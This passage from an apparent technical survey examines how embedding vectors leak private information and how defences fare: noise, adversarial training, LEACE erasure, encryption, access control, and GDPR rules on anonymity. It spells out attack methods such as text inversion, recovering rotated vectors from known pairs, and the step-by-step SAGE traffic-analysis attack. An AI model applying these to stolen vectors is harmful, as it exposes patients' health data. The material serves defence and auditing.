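If a vector had two numbers with rescaled weights of 1.96 and 0.04, the noise added to each would be proportional to the square root of its weight, 1.4 and 0.2, so the first number would get seven times as much. Tsai and colleagues report that this method leaked less about the protected words and performed better on other tasks than two methods that spread the noise evenly, in tests on six datasets with three encoders and three attacks, including vec2text and GEIA.

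The formal guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it is a metric guarantee in which distance counts for more along the numbers that get little noise. Tsai and colleagues prove that it matches the guarantee for evenly spread noise up to a constant factor, but their smallest allowed weight is one millionth, so that factor can be as large as 1,000. The protection therefore depends on whether the weights put enough noise on every number that carries the secret. Santos and colleagues found that information about sex was spread redundantly over chest X-ray vectors. If diagnoses are spread the same way in text vectors, an attacker could read them from the numbers that received little noise.

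*TextCrafter* (2025), which also proposes carefully chosen noise, uses ε differently, as the maximum distance a vector may move from its original position. It counts a vector as protected if a decoder's reconstruction score falls by a set amount. This definition applies only to the decoder tested, whereas differential privacy's guarantee applies to every decoder.

Feng and colleagues embed different text instead of altering the vectors. A language model writes questions that each document could answer, and the database stores the vectors of ten of these questions in place of the document's own. The text that vec2text recovered from one question's vector shared 27% of its words with the document on average, compared with about 40% when they used noise. An attacker who knew the method and combined several vectors reached 34%. NDCG changed by between −0.075 and +0.038 across the ten collections,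 a wider range than with noise. The database also has to hold ten times as many vectors. For Maria's message, one of the questions might be "Can sertraline cause poor sleep?", which leaves out her name but reveals her drug.

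## Tests of adversarial training and attribute removal

Noise and rounding degrade all the information in a vector, including what makes it useful. A clinic that shares embeddings for one purpose may prefer to remove only what it wants to hide, such as a patient's race, her prescription or the wording of her message. Developers can try to do this while training the encoder or by editing the vectors afterwards.

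### An encoder against an attribute reader

Adversarial training pairs the encoder with a second model, the adversary, which tries to read a protected attribute from the encoder's output. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested the standard version. Write h(x) for the vector of a text x, y for the task label and s for the protected attribute. The adversary, adv, minimises its own prediction error,

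L(adv(h(x)), s),

while the encoder and the task classifier c together minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(adv(h(x)), s).

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls as the adversary's loss rises, and λ sets by how much. An adversary that gives the right answer a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.11, and one that can only guess between two answers has a loss of 0.69. With λ = 1, moving the adversary from 90% to guessing therefore lowers the encoder's loss by almost 0.6.

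Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets to predict either the mood or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They also trained an adversary to predict the race, gender or age of the tweet's author. The race labels are rough because they came from location and dialect. By the end of training, the adversary was about 50% accurate, which is chance here. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors, using the same design and data as the adversary.

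| Encoder's task | Attribute | New classifier, ordinary training | New classifier, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The new classifier predicted every attribute better than the adversary had. On tweets that the encoder hadn't seen in training, accuracy on race in the first row rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. This is probably because the adversary trained against an encoder that changed at every step, while the new classifier trained on the output of a fixed one. Larger adversaries, higher values of λ and several adversaries at once all reduced the leakage slightly, but none removed the attribute completely. With λ above 5, the encoder stopped learning its task.

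Later methods reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) compared five older methods, including a 2021 refinement of adversarial training, on tweets from the same dialect collection and on short biographies. When the encoder had been fine-tuned for the task, a new classifier still predicted the removed attribute 12 to 14 points better than chance, even after the best of the five methods had been applied. Adversarial training also requires control over the encoder, which a clinic that buys embeddings through an API doesn't have.

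### Learned defences against inversion

A clinic in that position could train a second network to rewrite the vectors it receives. Eguard, which Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion*, passes each vector e through a 24-layer transformer and stores the output e′, which has the same length. The stated aim is to make

α · I(x; e′) + (error on the intended tasks)

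as small as possible, where I(x; e′) is the mutual information between the text and the protected vector. The published equations give the first term the opposite sign, presumably by mistake. Since mutual information between words and numbers is hard to compute, another network first turns the text into numbers. The researchers also tried replacing this term with an attacker's loss, as in adversarial training, and that protected the text less well.

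The researchers attacked the vectors with GPT-2, much as GEIA does. Across four encoders and four text collections, the defence cut the attack's F1 score from between 82% and 99% to between 3% and 6%. Accuracy on the intended tasks, such as judging sentiment or finding a matching question, fell by at most 2.3 points. On OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack's F1 fell from 94% to 5%. Unlike most tests of noise, this one included attackers who knew the defence. An attacker who trained on protected vectors reached an F1 of about 6%, and one who trained a network to undo the rewriting recovered less than 8% of the tokens. Protection and accuracy both dropped when the researchers applied a defence network trained for one encoder to another, so the clinic would have to retrain the network whenever it changed encoders.

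These numbers seem to overstate the protection. One of the intended tasks was to write a summary from the vector alone, and summaries from the protected vectors were almost as good as those from the original vectors (ROUGE 38 to 39, against 38 to 40). If a decoder can still write a good summary, the gist of the text is still in the vector, so the F1 of 4% probably reflects the limits of the GPT-2 attacker more than the amount of information left. For Maria Keller's message, a good summary would include the drug and the depression.

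STEER, a later method from *Transform Before You Query* (2025), also applies a learned transformation to the vectors. It cut vec2text's ROUGE-L from 77 to between 18 and 22, and its BLEU from 52 to below 3. Search recall among the first 300 results fell by about 1%. A harder test would give the attacker some texts paired with their transformed vectors. One version of STEER is a linear map, and ALGEN needed only about a thousand pairs to fit a linear map between two encoders.

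### LEACE and equal averages

Concept erasure has a narrower goal, which is to hide one named attribute in finished vectors. The best-understood method is LEACE, which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. They proved that no linear classifier can use a set of vectors to predict an attribute exactly when every group has the same average vector:

E[e | s = 1] = E[e | s = 0].

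One direction of the proof is short. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector, so groups with the same average vector get the same average score. Under any convex loss, which includes the usual ones, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score. The classifier therefore can't do better than giving everyone that score.

Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE is the linear edit that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

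r(e) = e − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (e − μ).

Here μ is the average of all the vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which measures how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. LEACE subtracts the average from each vector and rescales the result so that the data spreads equally in all directions. P then extracts the part of each rescaled vector that lies along the line between the two groups' averages. LEACE undoes the rescaling on that part and subtracts it from the original vector.

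Suppose an encoder returns two numbers per patient. Two patients who take sertraline have the vectors (2, 1) and (0, −1), and two who don't have (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the first number partly reveals the prescription. The covariance matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and for these data the formula reduces to

r(e₁, e₂) = (e₂, e₂).

Each group becomes (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every vector moves by a distance of 1. Setting the first number to zero would also make the averages equal, but it would move two vectors by 2 and double the mean squared change.

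Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT vectors of short biographies. Logistic regression could then predict the person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers on the data used to fit the edit. The two groups in the example became identical, but groups can have equal averages and still differ. If one group has the values 2 and −2 and the other has 1 and −1, both average zero, so logistic regression can't separate them. A classifier that uses distance from zero separates them perfectly. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method could hide an attribute from all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the vectors, unless its designer knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could hold the attribute in encrypted form, and an eraser would have no practical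 way to find it.

### When the attribute goes with the diagnosis

LEACE makes the groups' mean embeddings equal over the whole population. He et al. prove that this is the wrong target when the attribute is correlated with the permitted task, as a prescription is with a diagnosis.

Suppose the clinic releases vectors so that others can predict depression, and someone computes a linear score from them. If the score reveals nothing about sertraline beyond the diagnosis, its average depends only on the diagnosis. Call the average g₁ for patients with depression and g₀ for the rest. A share p₁ of the patients on sertraline have depression, and a share p₀ of the others do. The average scores of the two prescription groups are then

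g₀ + p₁(g₁ − g₀) and g₀ + p₀(g₁ − g₀),

which differ by β(g₁ − g₀), where β = p₁ − p₀. LEACE forces this difference to be zero. If β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀, and the score is useless for predicting depression. With the earlier figures of 80% and 20%, a score that averages 1 for depressed patients and 0 for others would average 0.8 in one prescription group and 0.2 in the other, which LEACE doesn't allow.

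A release that passes LEACE's test must therefore either lose its linear signal for the task or keep some linear conditional leakage. He et al. prove a matching result for all classifiers. If the vectors are fully independent of the attribute, any score informative about the diagnosis must leak something about the attribute among patients with the same diagnosis.

The loss of usefulness occurs mainly in pairs of patients who fit the usual pattern. He and colleagues derive an approximate formula for this loss, in which LEACE reduces the probability that a linear score ranks such a pair correctly from Φ(Δ/√2) to about Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2), where Δ measures how far apart the score places the two diagnoses. For β = 0.77, the value in their X-ray collection, a score that ranked 90% of these pairs correctly would rank about 62% correctly after LEACE.

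### Chest tubes and faces after LEACE

The X-ray collection contains 19,237 images from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Collapsed lung is again the task label, and the chest tube is the attribute to hide. He and colleagues fitted LEACE and their own variant, task-conditional LEACE, to vectors from the encoder RAD-DINO for some patients, then attacked the vectors of others. The attacker had known examples and used the better of logistic regression and a small neural network. All figures below are AUROCs.

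| | Original vectors | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all patients together | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

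After LEACE, the vectors passed both of the usual audits, but the attack still reached an AUROC of 0.771 within each diagnosis. The first audit trains a linear classifier to detect tubes and checks that its AUROC is 0.5. It was exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, but this is mathematically guaranteed, so it is no evidence about other patients or other classifiers. The second audit compares the attack with imputation. On all patients together, the attack reached 0.804, below the 0.886 that imputation can reach here.

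LEACE also substantially reduced performance for the honest user. The linear classifier's performance at detecting collapsed lungs fell by 0.176, and 73% of this loss came from pairs in which only one patient had a tube. Collapsed lungs became harder to detect in treated patients than in untreated ones. The neural network's performance fell by only 0.021, because LEACE had hidden the link between tubes and collapsed lungs from linear classifiers without removing it.

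Two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, showed the same pattern. After LEACE, a neural network attacking their vectors within each diagnosis scored 0.723 for DINOv2 and 0.731 for BiomedCLIP.

The researchers repeated the test on celebrity photographs, using four general-purpose encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. Within groups that shared the task attribute, the average AUROC after LEACE ranged from 0.860 to 0.900 across the encoders, and at least 91% of the original conditional leakage remained. These attributes aren't private, but the experiment shows that the chest-tube result wasn't limited to one hospital or one encoder.

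### Erasing within each diagnosis

Task-conditional LEACE uses the same formula with a different P. It finds the direction that separates patients with a tube from those without, once among patients with a collapsed lung and once among everyone else, and removes both directions. The link between tubes and collapsed lungs stays in the vectors, since anyone allowed to know the diagnosis can already use it. The hospital needs the tube and collapsed-lung labels to fit the edit, but not to apply it to new patients.

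This cut the linear classifier's loss from 0.176 to 0.042 and left conditional leakage almost unchanged. Nonlinear attackers still reached 0.767. Logistic regression did slightly better than after LEACE, probably because only 170 images show a tube without a collapsed lung, which is very little data for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When the researchers instead fitted the edit on the same vectors they released, logistic regression fell to about chance within each diagnosis, though a neural network still reached 0.655.

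Auditing all patients together would wrongly rank task-conditional LEACE as leakier than LEACE (AUROC 0.857 against 0.804). Most of the difference comes from inference from the diagnosis, which is permitted.

The variant helps only when the task and the attribute are strongly related. On the face photographs, where most task-attribute pairs were weakly related, its average benefit did not pass the significance test that He and colleagues had set in advance. In the most strongly related third of task-attribute pairs, it removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused on pairs of people who differed in the hidden attribute.

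### Subtracting the attribute

Kim and colleagues tested X-ray vectors by subtracting the part that a linear model can predict from an attribute. The same subtraction can also serve as a defence, which Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) proposed for chest X-rays in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*. The hospital must know the attribute of every patient whose vector it releases, including new patients.

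The edit can also make leakage worse. Suppose an embedding is a single number, 1 for patients with depression and 0 for everyone else, so it reveals nothing about sertraline use beyond what the diagnosis implies. If the average is 0.8 among patients who take sertraline and 0.2 among the others, the edit subtracts 0.8 from the first group's numbers and 0.2 from the second's. Patients who take sertraline then have values of 0.2 or −0.8, while the others have 0.8 or −0.2, so anyone who knows these values can tell exactly who takes the drug.

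| | With depression | Without depression |
|---|---|---|
| Takes sertraline | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Doesn't take it | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Each combination now has its own number, so an attacker with a few known examples can read off both the diagnosis and the prescription.

He and colleagues found this effect in the X-rays. After the edit, a neural network that predicted chest tubes within each diagnosis improved from 0.877 to 0.944 on RAD-DINO vectors and from 0.803 to 0.946 on BiomedCLIP vectors. A hospital that applied the edit to protect its patients would have made this information easier to recover.

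### Erasing against nonlinear classifiers

Akbari and colleagues built Obliviator to hide an attribute from nonlinear classifiers as well. It relies on a measure of dependence called HSIC, which searches for smooth functions of the vector that vary together with the attribute. For the groups with values 2, −2 and 1, −1, squaring is such a function. With suitable settings, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent. Obliviator trains a small network to minimise, roughly,

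HSIC(e′, s) − HSIC(e′, y),

so that the new vector e′ loses the attribute and keeps the task. It does this in many small rounds, because one large step got stuck before it had removed the attribute.

In tests on tweets and biographies, Obliviator reduced the best attacking classifier's accuracy to about chance. The loss in task accuracy depended on how strongly the attribute was correlated with the task. On tweets where race and mood were unrelated, reducing accuracy on race to 55% lowered accuracy on mood from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one race group wrote 80% of the tweets in one mood class and 20% in the other, accuracy on mood fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Removing the last traces of the attribute took most of the computing time. For biographies embedded with a fine-tuned BERT, a run took 98 minutes on one graphics processor, including 93 minutes to lower accuracy on gender from 63% to chance.

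*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) offers a guarantee for a different design. An encoder produces a representation that must be independent of the attribute, and a decoder must rebuild the original vector from that representation and the attribute. The decoder gets the attribute separately, so the encoder can leave it out. The guarantee holds if training achieves independence, which adversarial training fell short of. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) describes the general problem as still largely open.

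The second proof by He and colleagues applies to all of these methods. If the attribute is correlated with the task, any useful release still leaks the attribute once the task label is known, even if the release is perfectly independent of the attribute overall. A nonlinear eraser that works within each diagnosis would avoid this conflict, but they don't provide one.

### What an audit must test

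An audit can only rule out the attackers it tests, and several of the failures above came from testing the wrong ones. A clinic that wants to release embeddings with attributes removed should do at least the following.

1. Finish the defence first, then train new attackers on protected vectors. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary was at chance when a new classifier was not, and Wang and colleagues recovered much more text from noisy vectors once their attack accounted for the noise. The test patients must be absent from the data used to fit the eraser and the attackers.
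2. Use several kinds of classifier and report the best result. In one of Akbari and colleagues' experiments, neural networks were at chance while a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, reached about 80%. The networks caught up once the researchers had compressed the vectors, so the attribute had been there all along.
3. Measure the attack among people with the same task label, and report each group separately, because an average can hide a group in which the attack works well.
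4. Find out how high a useless attack can score by chance. He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis and found that an AUROC of up to about 0.578 could be noise. Small groups make this worse. Some of their validation sets contained a single image with a tube and no collapsed lung.
5. Test for the other leaks too. Removing sex, race and age from chest X-ray vectors barely changed how well Askari and Golnari could identify training members, and nothing in LEACE's guarantee prevents an attacker from linking two scans or rebuilding a text.

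The clinic should also measure task performance with both linear and nonlinear classifiers, since LEACE reduced the linear classifier's performance eight times as much. If the audit finds that a neural network can still predict the attribute, He and colleagues advise using a nonlinear eraser that works within each task group, or limiting who receives the vectors and what they may do with them.

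## Encryption, access control and restricted outputs

Noise, rounding and attribute removal change what a vector contains. A company can also leave its vectors intact and limit who can read them.

### Encryption at rest

Encryption at rest scrambles the database's files with a key that the running software holds. A thief who takes a disk or a backup without the key cannot attempt inversion, attribute inference, linkage or membership inference.

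*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) found that the major vendors encrypt only disks and network connections. The vectors stay readable in memory and through the query interface. An intruder with the application's password gets usable vectors because the software decrypts them for every authorised request. An attacker who controls the server process, as the flaw in Chroma allowed, also gets usable vectors.

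Encryption can also make deletion effective. Databases that use HNSW, a common type of index, often only mark a vector as deleted and leave its numbers in the file. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) ran vec2text on these leftover vectors and could still weakly reconstruct the text, with a ROUGE-L of 21 out of 100. Encrypting the vectors and then destroying the key reduced the score to 0.

### Why a secret rotation fails

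Some owners disguise their vectors before uploading them. Multiplying them all by a secret number is easy to undo, so a stronger disguise multiplies every vector by a secret rotation matrix R, for which RᵀR = I. Search still works, because

(Re)·(Rf) = eᵀRᵀRf = e·f.

The same property lets an attacker recover the original vectors. Suppose the attacker knows an original vector e₁ and its disguised version v₁ = Re₁. For any stolen vector v = Re, the attacker can compute v·v₁, which equals e·e₁ and so gives one linear equation in the unknown entries of e. If the attacker has as many such pairs as e has entries, and the known original vectors are linearly independent, the equations determine e completely.

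In two dimensions, suppose the attacker knows that (1, 0) became (0.6, 0.8) and that (0.6, 0.8) became (−0.28, 0.96). The stolen vector is (0, 1), and its original is (x, y). The first pair gives x = 0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The second gives 0.6x + 0.8y = 0 × (−0.28) + 1 × 0.96 = 0.96, so y = 0.6. The attacker now has the original, (0.8, 0.6), and can pass it to an ordinary decoder.

An attacker can often identify a document with fewer pairs than it takes to recover its vector. In *SHARD*'s test on rotated vectors of 192 numbers, an attacker with 192 pairs could recover the vectors almost exactly. With 100 pairs, the attacker could still pick the right document from 10,000 every time, and with 50 pairs, 72% of the time. When the attacker also had a reference collection containing the private paragraphs, 100 pairs were enough to find the exact paragraph among 100,500 candidates in 99.8% of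 cases.

This weakness has been known since at least 2009, when *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* described an attack on rotated databases. *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (2025) proves that a related family of schemes, which multiply documents by a secret matrix and queries by its inverse, also fails against an attacker who has known pairs of original and encrypted vectors.

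*SHARD* gives each group of similar vectors its own rotation to make pairs less useful for inversion. With 256 groups, an attacker needed 8,192 pairs to identify 90% of the vectors, up from 32 with a single rotation. However, rotation doesn't change a vector's length, and the method leaves a short part of each vector unrotated to guide the search. When the owner released the data again under new keys, either the lengths or the unrotated parts were enough to link at least 99.9% of the records that appeared in both releases.

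### A different key for each group of users

Some research systems use secret transformations for access control. Each group of users has its own key, so a query from one group matches only that group's documents. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested two such schemes, a combination of the two, and an encryption method that keeps distances roughly intact. No search returned a document from another group in any of the four tests.

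The schemes protected little else. With 200 to 400 pairs from the target group, an attacker could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least 80% of the correct top ten results. With 200 to 1,800 pairs, the attacker could forge a query that worked in that group. This attacker is a user who colludes with the database company, so the test measures the protection that remains once pairs have leaked.

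The company can learn something even without any pairs. Nouyep and colleagues ran a standard clustering algorithm on the stored vectors, and it sorted them by group almost perfectly. If a clinic gave its psychiatry department a separate key, the company could separate that department's records from the rest, and might guess from their number or activity which department they belonged to.

### Encryption that keeps approximate distances

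Distance-comparison-preserving encryption (DCPE) multiplies each vector by a secret factor and adds a small random shift. The server can then search the encrypted vectors without decrypting them, but they still reveal roughly which records are similar.

DCPE barely slows search. In *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, 2026), a DCPE scheme called SAP ran as fast as unencrypted search. That test set the random shift to zero, however, so it doesn't measure accuracy at a protective setting. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the true top 100 results a search found in Quiver, another DCPE system. The search found about 99% with the smallest shift tested and 69% to 77% with the largest.

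The shift also gives limited protection. Nouyep and colleagues attacked DCPE, and 300 to 400 pairs were again enough. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) proposes encrypting documents and queries differently, so that the server can compare a query with a document but not two documents with each other.

### Computing on encrypted vectors

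Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers it can't read. If a clinic encrypts a query (3, 4, 0) and a stored vector (4, 3, 0), the server can multiply the encrypted entries, add the products and return an encryption of the similarity score, 24. Only the clinic, which holds the key, can decrypt it.

Encryption itself hardly affects search accuracy. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, found that scores computed under encryption matched unencrypted ones to about 0.0001. The accuracy losses come from shortcuts that make the search practical. On 1.39 billion image vectors, their system had the correct image among its top ten results 90% of the time and took 6.1 seconds per query. A faster setting took 1.8 seconds and succeeded 78% of the time. These times exclude network transfer and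 decryption by the client.

Storage is the larger overhead. By their formula, the more accurate setting needs about 142 terabytes for the encrypted vectors, compared with about 2.8 terabytes unencrypted. Their prototype avoided this by keeping the database readable on the server and encrypting rows as needed, which a real deployment couldn't do.

Kermarrec and colleagues compared the search speeds of several cryptographic schemes on 8.8 million passages, using one server. EMVP and BNTM also compute similarities on encrypted vectors, although they are not fully homomorphic. The speeds are for searches that find 90% of the true top ten results.

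| Scheme | Queries per second | Reply to each query | What the server learns from a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encryption | 48.7 | 80 bytes | Everything |
| SAP | 53.4 | 80 bytes | Approximate distances |
| EMVP | 12.0 | 126 MB | Which clusters of vectors it searches |
| BNTM | 1.1 | 1.6 MB | Which clusters of vectors it searches |

The client and server ran on the same machine, so the speeds don't include the time needed to send replies over a network. On a 100-megabit connection, EMVP's reply would take about ten seconds. A fifth scheme, Tiptoe, also hides which clusters a query searches, but it would need an estimated 46 seconds per query on a collection of this size. On a smaller collection, it found at most 28% of the true top ten results.

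Products that advertise encrypted search may protect only the query. The system in *GoldenRetriever* (2026) encrypts the query but keeps the document vectors readable on the server, so a stolen copy of the vectors is as easy to invert as it would be without encrypted search. The system in *PRAG* (2026) encrypts both the query and the document vectors.

Encrypting the stored vectors too stops a thief without the client's key from using them for inversion, attribute inference or linkage, but it doesn't stop an intruder in the clinic's own application, which has the key.

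### What the search traffic gives away

A server that can't read any vector may still see which records each search returns. Zhang, He and colleagues built an attack called SAGE that uses only this information.

1. The attacker records the identifiers that each search returns.
2. For every two records, they divide the number of searches that returned both by the number that returned at least one. Records returned together in two of three searches get 2/3.
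3. They group records with high scores, which tend to concern the same subject.
4. They name the groups with the help of a few records whose subject they already know.

The attacker knew the subjects of 1% of the records in Quiver's encrypted database. After 2,000 searches, the attack identified the correct topic, out of four, for 84% of news articles. For medical exam questions, it identified the correct subject, out of 21, 47% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the most common subject. Strong encryption noise made almost no difference. An attacker who knew only how common each subject was did well on news (62%) but worse than guessing on the medical questions.

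Replacing the identifiers with fixed pseudonyms doesn't help, since the attacker only needs to recognise a record when it reappears. Zhang and colleagues found that regularly changing the pseudonyms weakened the attack, but tested this only under the idealised assumption that nothing else linked the records.

Homomorphic search can leak in a similar way. In Isozaki and colleagues' system, the client decrypts the scores for 1,000 large groups and then requests the contents of the best 16. From these requests alone, an observer recovered 72% of each group's true nearest neighbours. Requesting extra groups at random didn't help against an observer who saw the same query repeatedly and kept only the groups that recurred. Always requesting the same extra groups cut the recovery to about 2%, but required fetching more data.

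### Storing questions instead of documents

The shadow-query method, which Feng and colleagues published in September 2026, replaces each document's vector with the vectors of ten machine-written questions. It assumes an attacker who wants the documents, has copied the vectors and can query the encoder, but doesn't have the table that links questions to documents. The application needs that table for every search.

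An attacker who knew about the method took one stolen vector, found the nine most similar ones, decoded all ten with vec2text and used a language model to reconstruct the document. The reconstruction shared 21% to 45% of its words with the original, depending on the collection. Part of the difficulty was finding the right ten vectors, which an intruder who also copied the table would not have to do. The ten questions together contained 48% to 80% of the document's words, so the exposure could be considerably higher.

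The documents in this test had only 32 tokens. On full-length scientific abstracts, NDCG, a measure of search quality, rose from 0.592 to 0.649, but the attack model couldn't handle texts of that length. Feng and colleagues used a language model with 32 billion parameters to write the questions and don't report how long it took. A clinic with 100,000 passages would need a million questions and would have to run the model itself or send its documents to another company.

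The tests covered only inversion, not linkage or membership inference. The questions are about the document's subject, so a classifier could probably still find the diagnosis.

### Plain measures

Most of these need no new cryptography, but each works only against certain people.

| Measure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate database and key for each customer | All four goals, for other customers | All four, for the operator and anyone who breaks into that customer's database |
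| Checking permissions before the search | All four, for users searching beyond their permissions | All four, for anyone who can read the database directly |
| Rate limits | None completely, but they slow inversion that relies on queries | Attribute inference, linkage and membership inference, which need few queries |
| Minimum similarity for results | None, though it can help to hide which encoder the service uses | All four, and an empty answer can reveal that a record is absent |
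| Returning labels instead of vectors | Inversion and linkage, for the most part | Attributes that the label gives away, and membership inference from confidence scores |
| Removing names before embedding | Recovery of the names | The rest of the text, and the other three goals |
| Running the encoder locally | All four, for the embedding company | All four, for anyone who gets the vectors |

Whether a system checks permissions before or after searching affects search quality as well as secrecy. When Nouyep and colleagues searched a shared collection without any check, every query returned at least one document that the user wasn't allowed to see, and 86% of all results were unauthorised. Deleting these afterwards would leave one or two results out of ten. When permissions were checked first, the search found 44% of the relevant passages that the user was allowed to see, up from 28%.

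How well rate limits work depends on the attack. At 1,000 requests a day, collecting vec2text's five million training pairs would take almost 14 years, but an attacker could collect the thousand pairs ALGEN needs in one day. If the encoder is public, the attacker can run it locally, and the limit doesn't apply.

A service that withholds vectors can still reveal them through exact similarity scores. The score for a query vector q is q·e, which gives a linear equation in the unknown vector e, so an attacker who can embed the queries needs about 1,536 different ones to work out a vector of 1,536 numbers. *Exploring Privacy Preservation in Outsourced K-Nearest Neighbors with Multiple Data Owners* (2015) describes the same problem with distances. Each known distance places the vector on a sphere around the query, and in d dimensions d + 1 suitable spheres meet at a single point. A service can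 make the calculation harder by returning only the order of the results or by rounding the scores.

Removing names is one of the few measures that still helps after a complete breach, but Maria's drug, her diagnosis and the month she started treatment would remain in the vector. Removing names does not protect brain scans, because the anatomy itself identifies the patient.

Running the encoder locally keeps the text away from the embedding company, and keeping the encoder private also stops outsiders from making the queries that most attacks need. Vec2vec doesn't need to query the encoder, but it works poorly on a small set of stolen vectors.

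## What the law and security standards require of developers

Data protection law requires some of these measures only if the vectors count as personal data, so a developer has to determine that first.

### When a vector is personal data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. The vector of Maria Keller's message relates to her because an encoder computed it from what she wrote about her health. Whether she is identifiable from it depends on who holds it.

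Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage in the regulation, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, interprets this test in detail in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data can be anonymous if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice, even if it isn't zero.

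The clinic has Maria's message and her patient file, so for the clinic the vector is personal data. It is also health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. According to the EDPB, a company that processes data on someone else's behalf, which the GDPR calls a processor, must judge whether the data is personal from its customer's perspective. If the clinic can identify Maria, the company that hosts the database must therefore treat the vector as personal data too, even if its own staff can't read a list of 1,536 numbers.

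### The judgment in EDPS v SRB

The answer is less obvious for a recipient that uses the data for its own purposes. The EU Court of Justice ruled on such a case on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could match the codes to the names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, agreed with them.

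The Court decided three points that bear on embeddings:

- A personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so the comments met the first half of the definition without further analysis.
- Coded data isn't personal data for everyone. It can be anonymous for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people in it.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the collector's perspective at the time of collection. The SRB could identify the authors, so it should have told them about Deloitte.

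If a clinic gave vectors without names to an independent research institute, the vectors could be anonymous for the institute. The clinic would still have to tell its patients about the institute.

### Testing vectors against the draft guidelines

The EDPB adopted its draft on 7 July 2026 and accepted comments until 30 October. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The draft discusses AI models and synthetic data as possible sources of personal information, but it doesn't appear to mention embeddings, so applying the draft to embeddings takes some interpretation.

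The draft sets three criteria. Data that meet all of them are anonymous, while data that fail one need further analysis.

1. **No Record Isolation.** No combination of values may be unique to one person. Two different texts practically never share a vector, so a collection with a separate vector for each patient will almost always fail.
2. **No Linkage.** Nobody should be able to connect a record to other data about the same person. Vectors of brain scans do badly here, as the matching attack by Bajar and colleagues showed. The draft expects readings of a bodily state that changes over time to do better.
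3. **No Inference.** Nobody should be able to draw a conclusion from the data that concerns one identifiable person, could affect that person's rights or interests, and goes beyond general knowledge.

The third criterion resembles the distinction between leakage and imputation. In the draft's example, someone who reads that green is a popular colour may guess that Connor likes green, but that doesn't make the sentence personal data about Connor. The EDPB suggests telling the two cases apart by repeating the inference on the data without the person's record. If Maria's vector were missing from the clinic's database, someone could still guess that a depressed patient takes sertraline, but nobody could reconstruct her message.

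An inference also has to be reliable enough to act on. In another example, an attacker estimates the salaries of a large workforce and gets one right, but can't tell which one. The EDPB doesn't count this as a failure to protect the data. Attacks with access to the encoder therefore matter more legally, because the attacker can check each reconstruction against the stolen vector.

If a technique identifies even one person in a collection, the holder must treat the whole collection as personal data unless it handles the affected records separately. If a clinic removes names before embedding patients' messages, most of the messages might be anonymous for the institute, but one patient who mentions a rare disease and her village could make the GDPR apply to all of them.

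### Which attackers count

The EDPB lists rogue employees, unethical companies, foreign intelligence agencies and cybercriminals among the parties developers may need to consider, depending on the circumstances. It advises against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. It also says time and cost generally don't rule out the known techniques, because people can rent the computing power they lack. The attack by Elaasar and Lopes on OpenAI's encoder fits that description.

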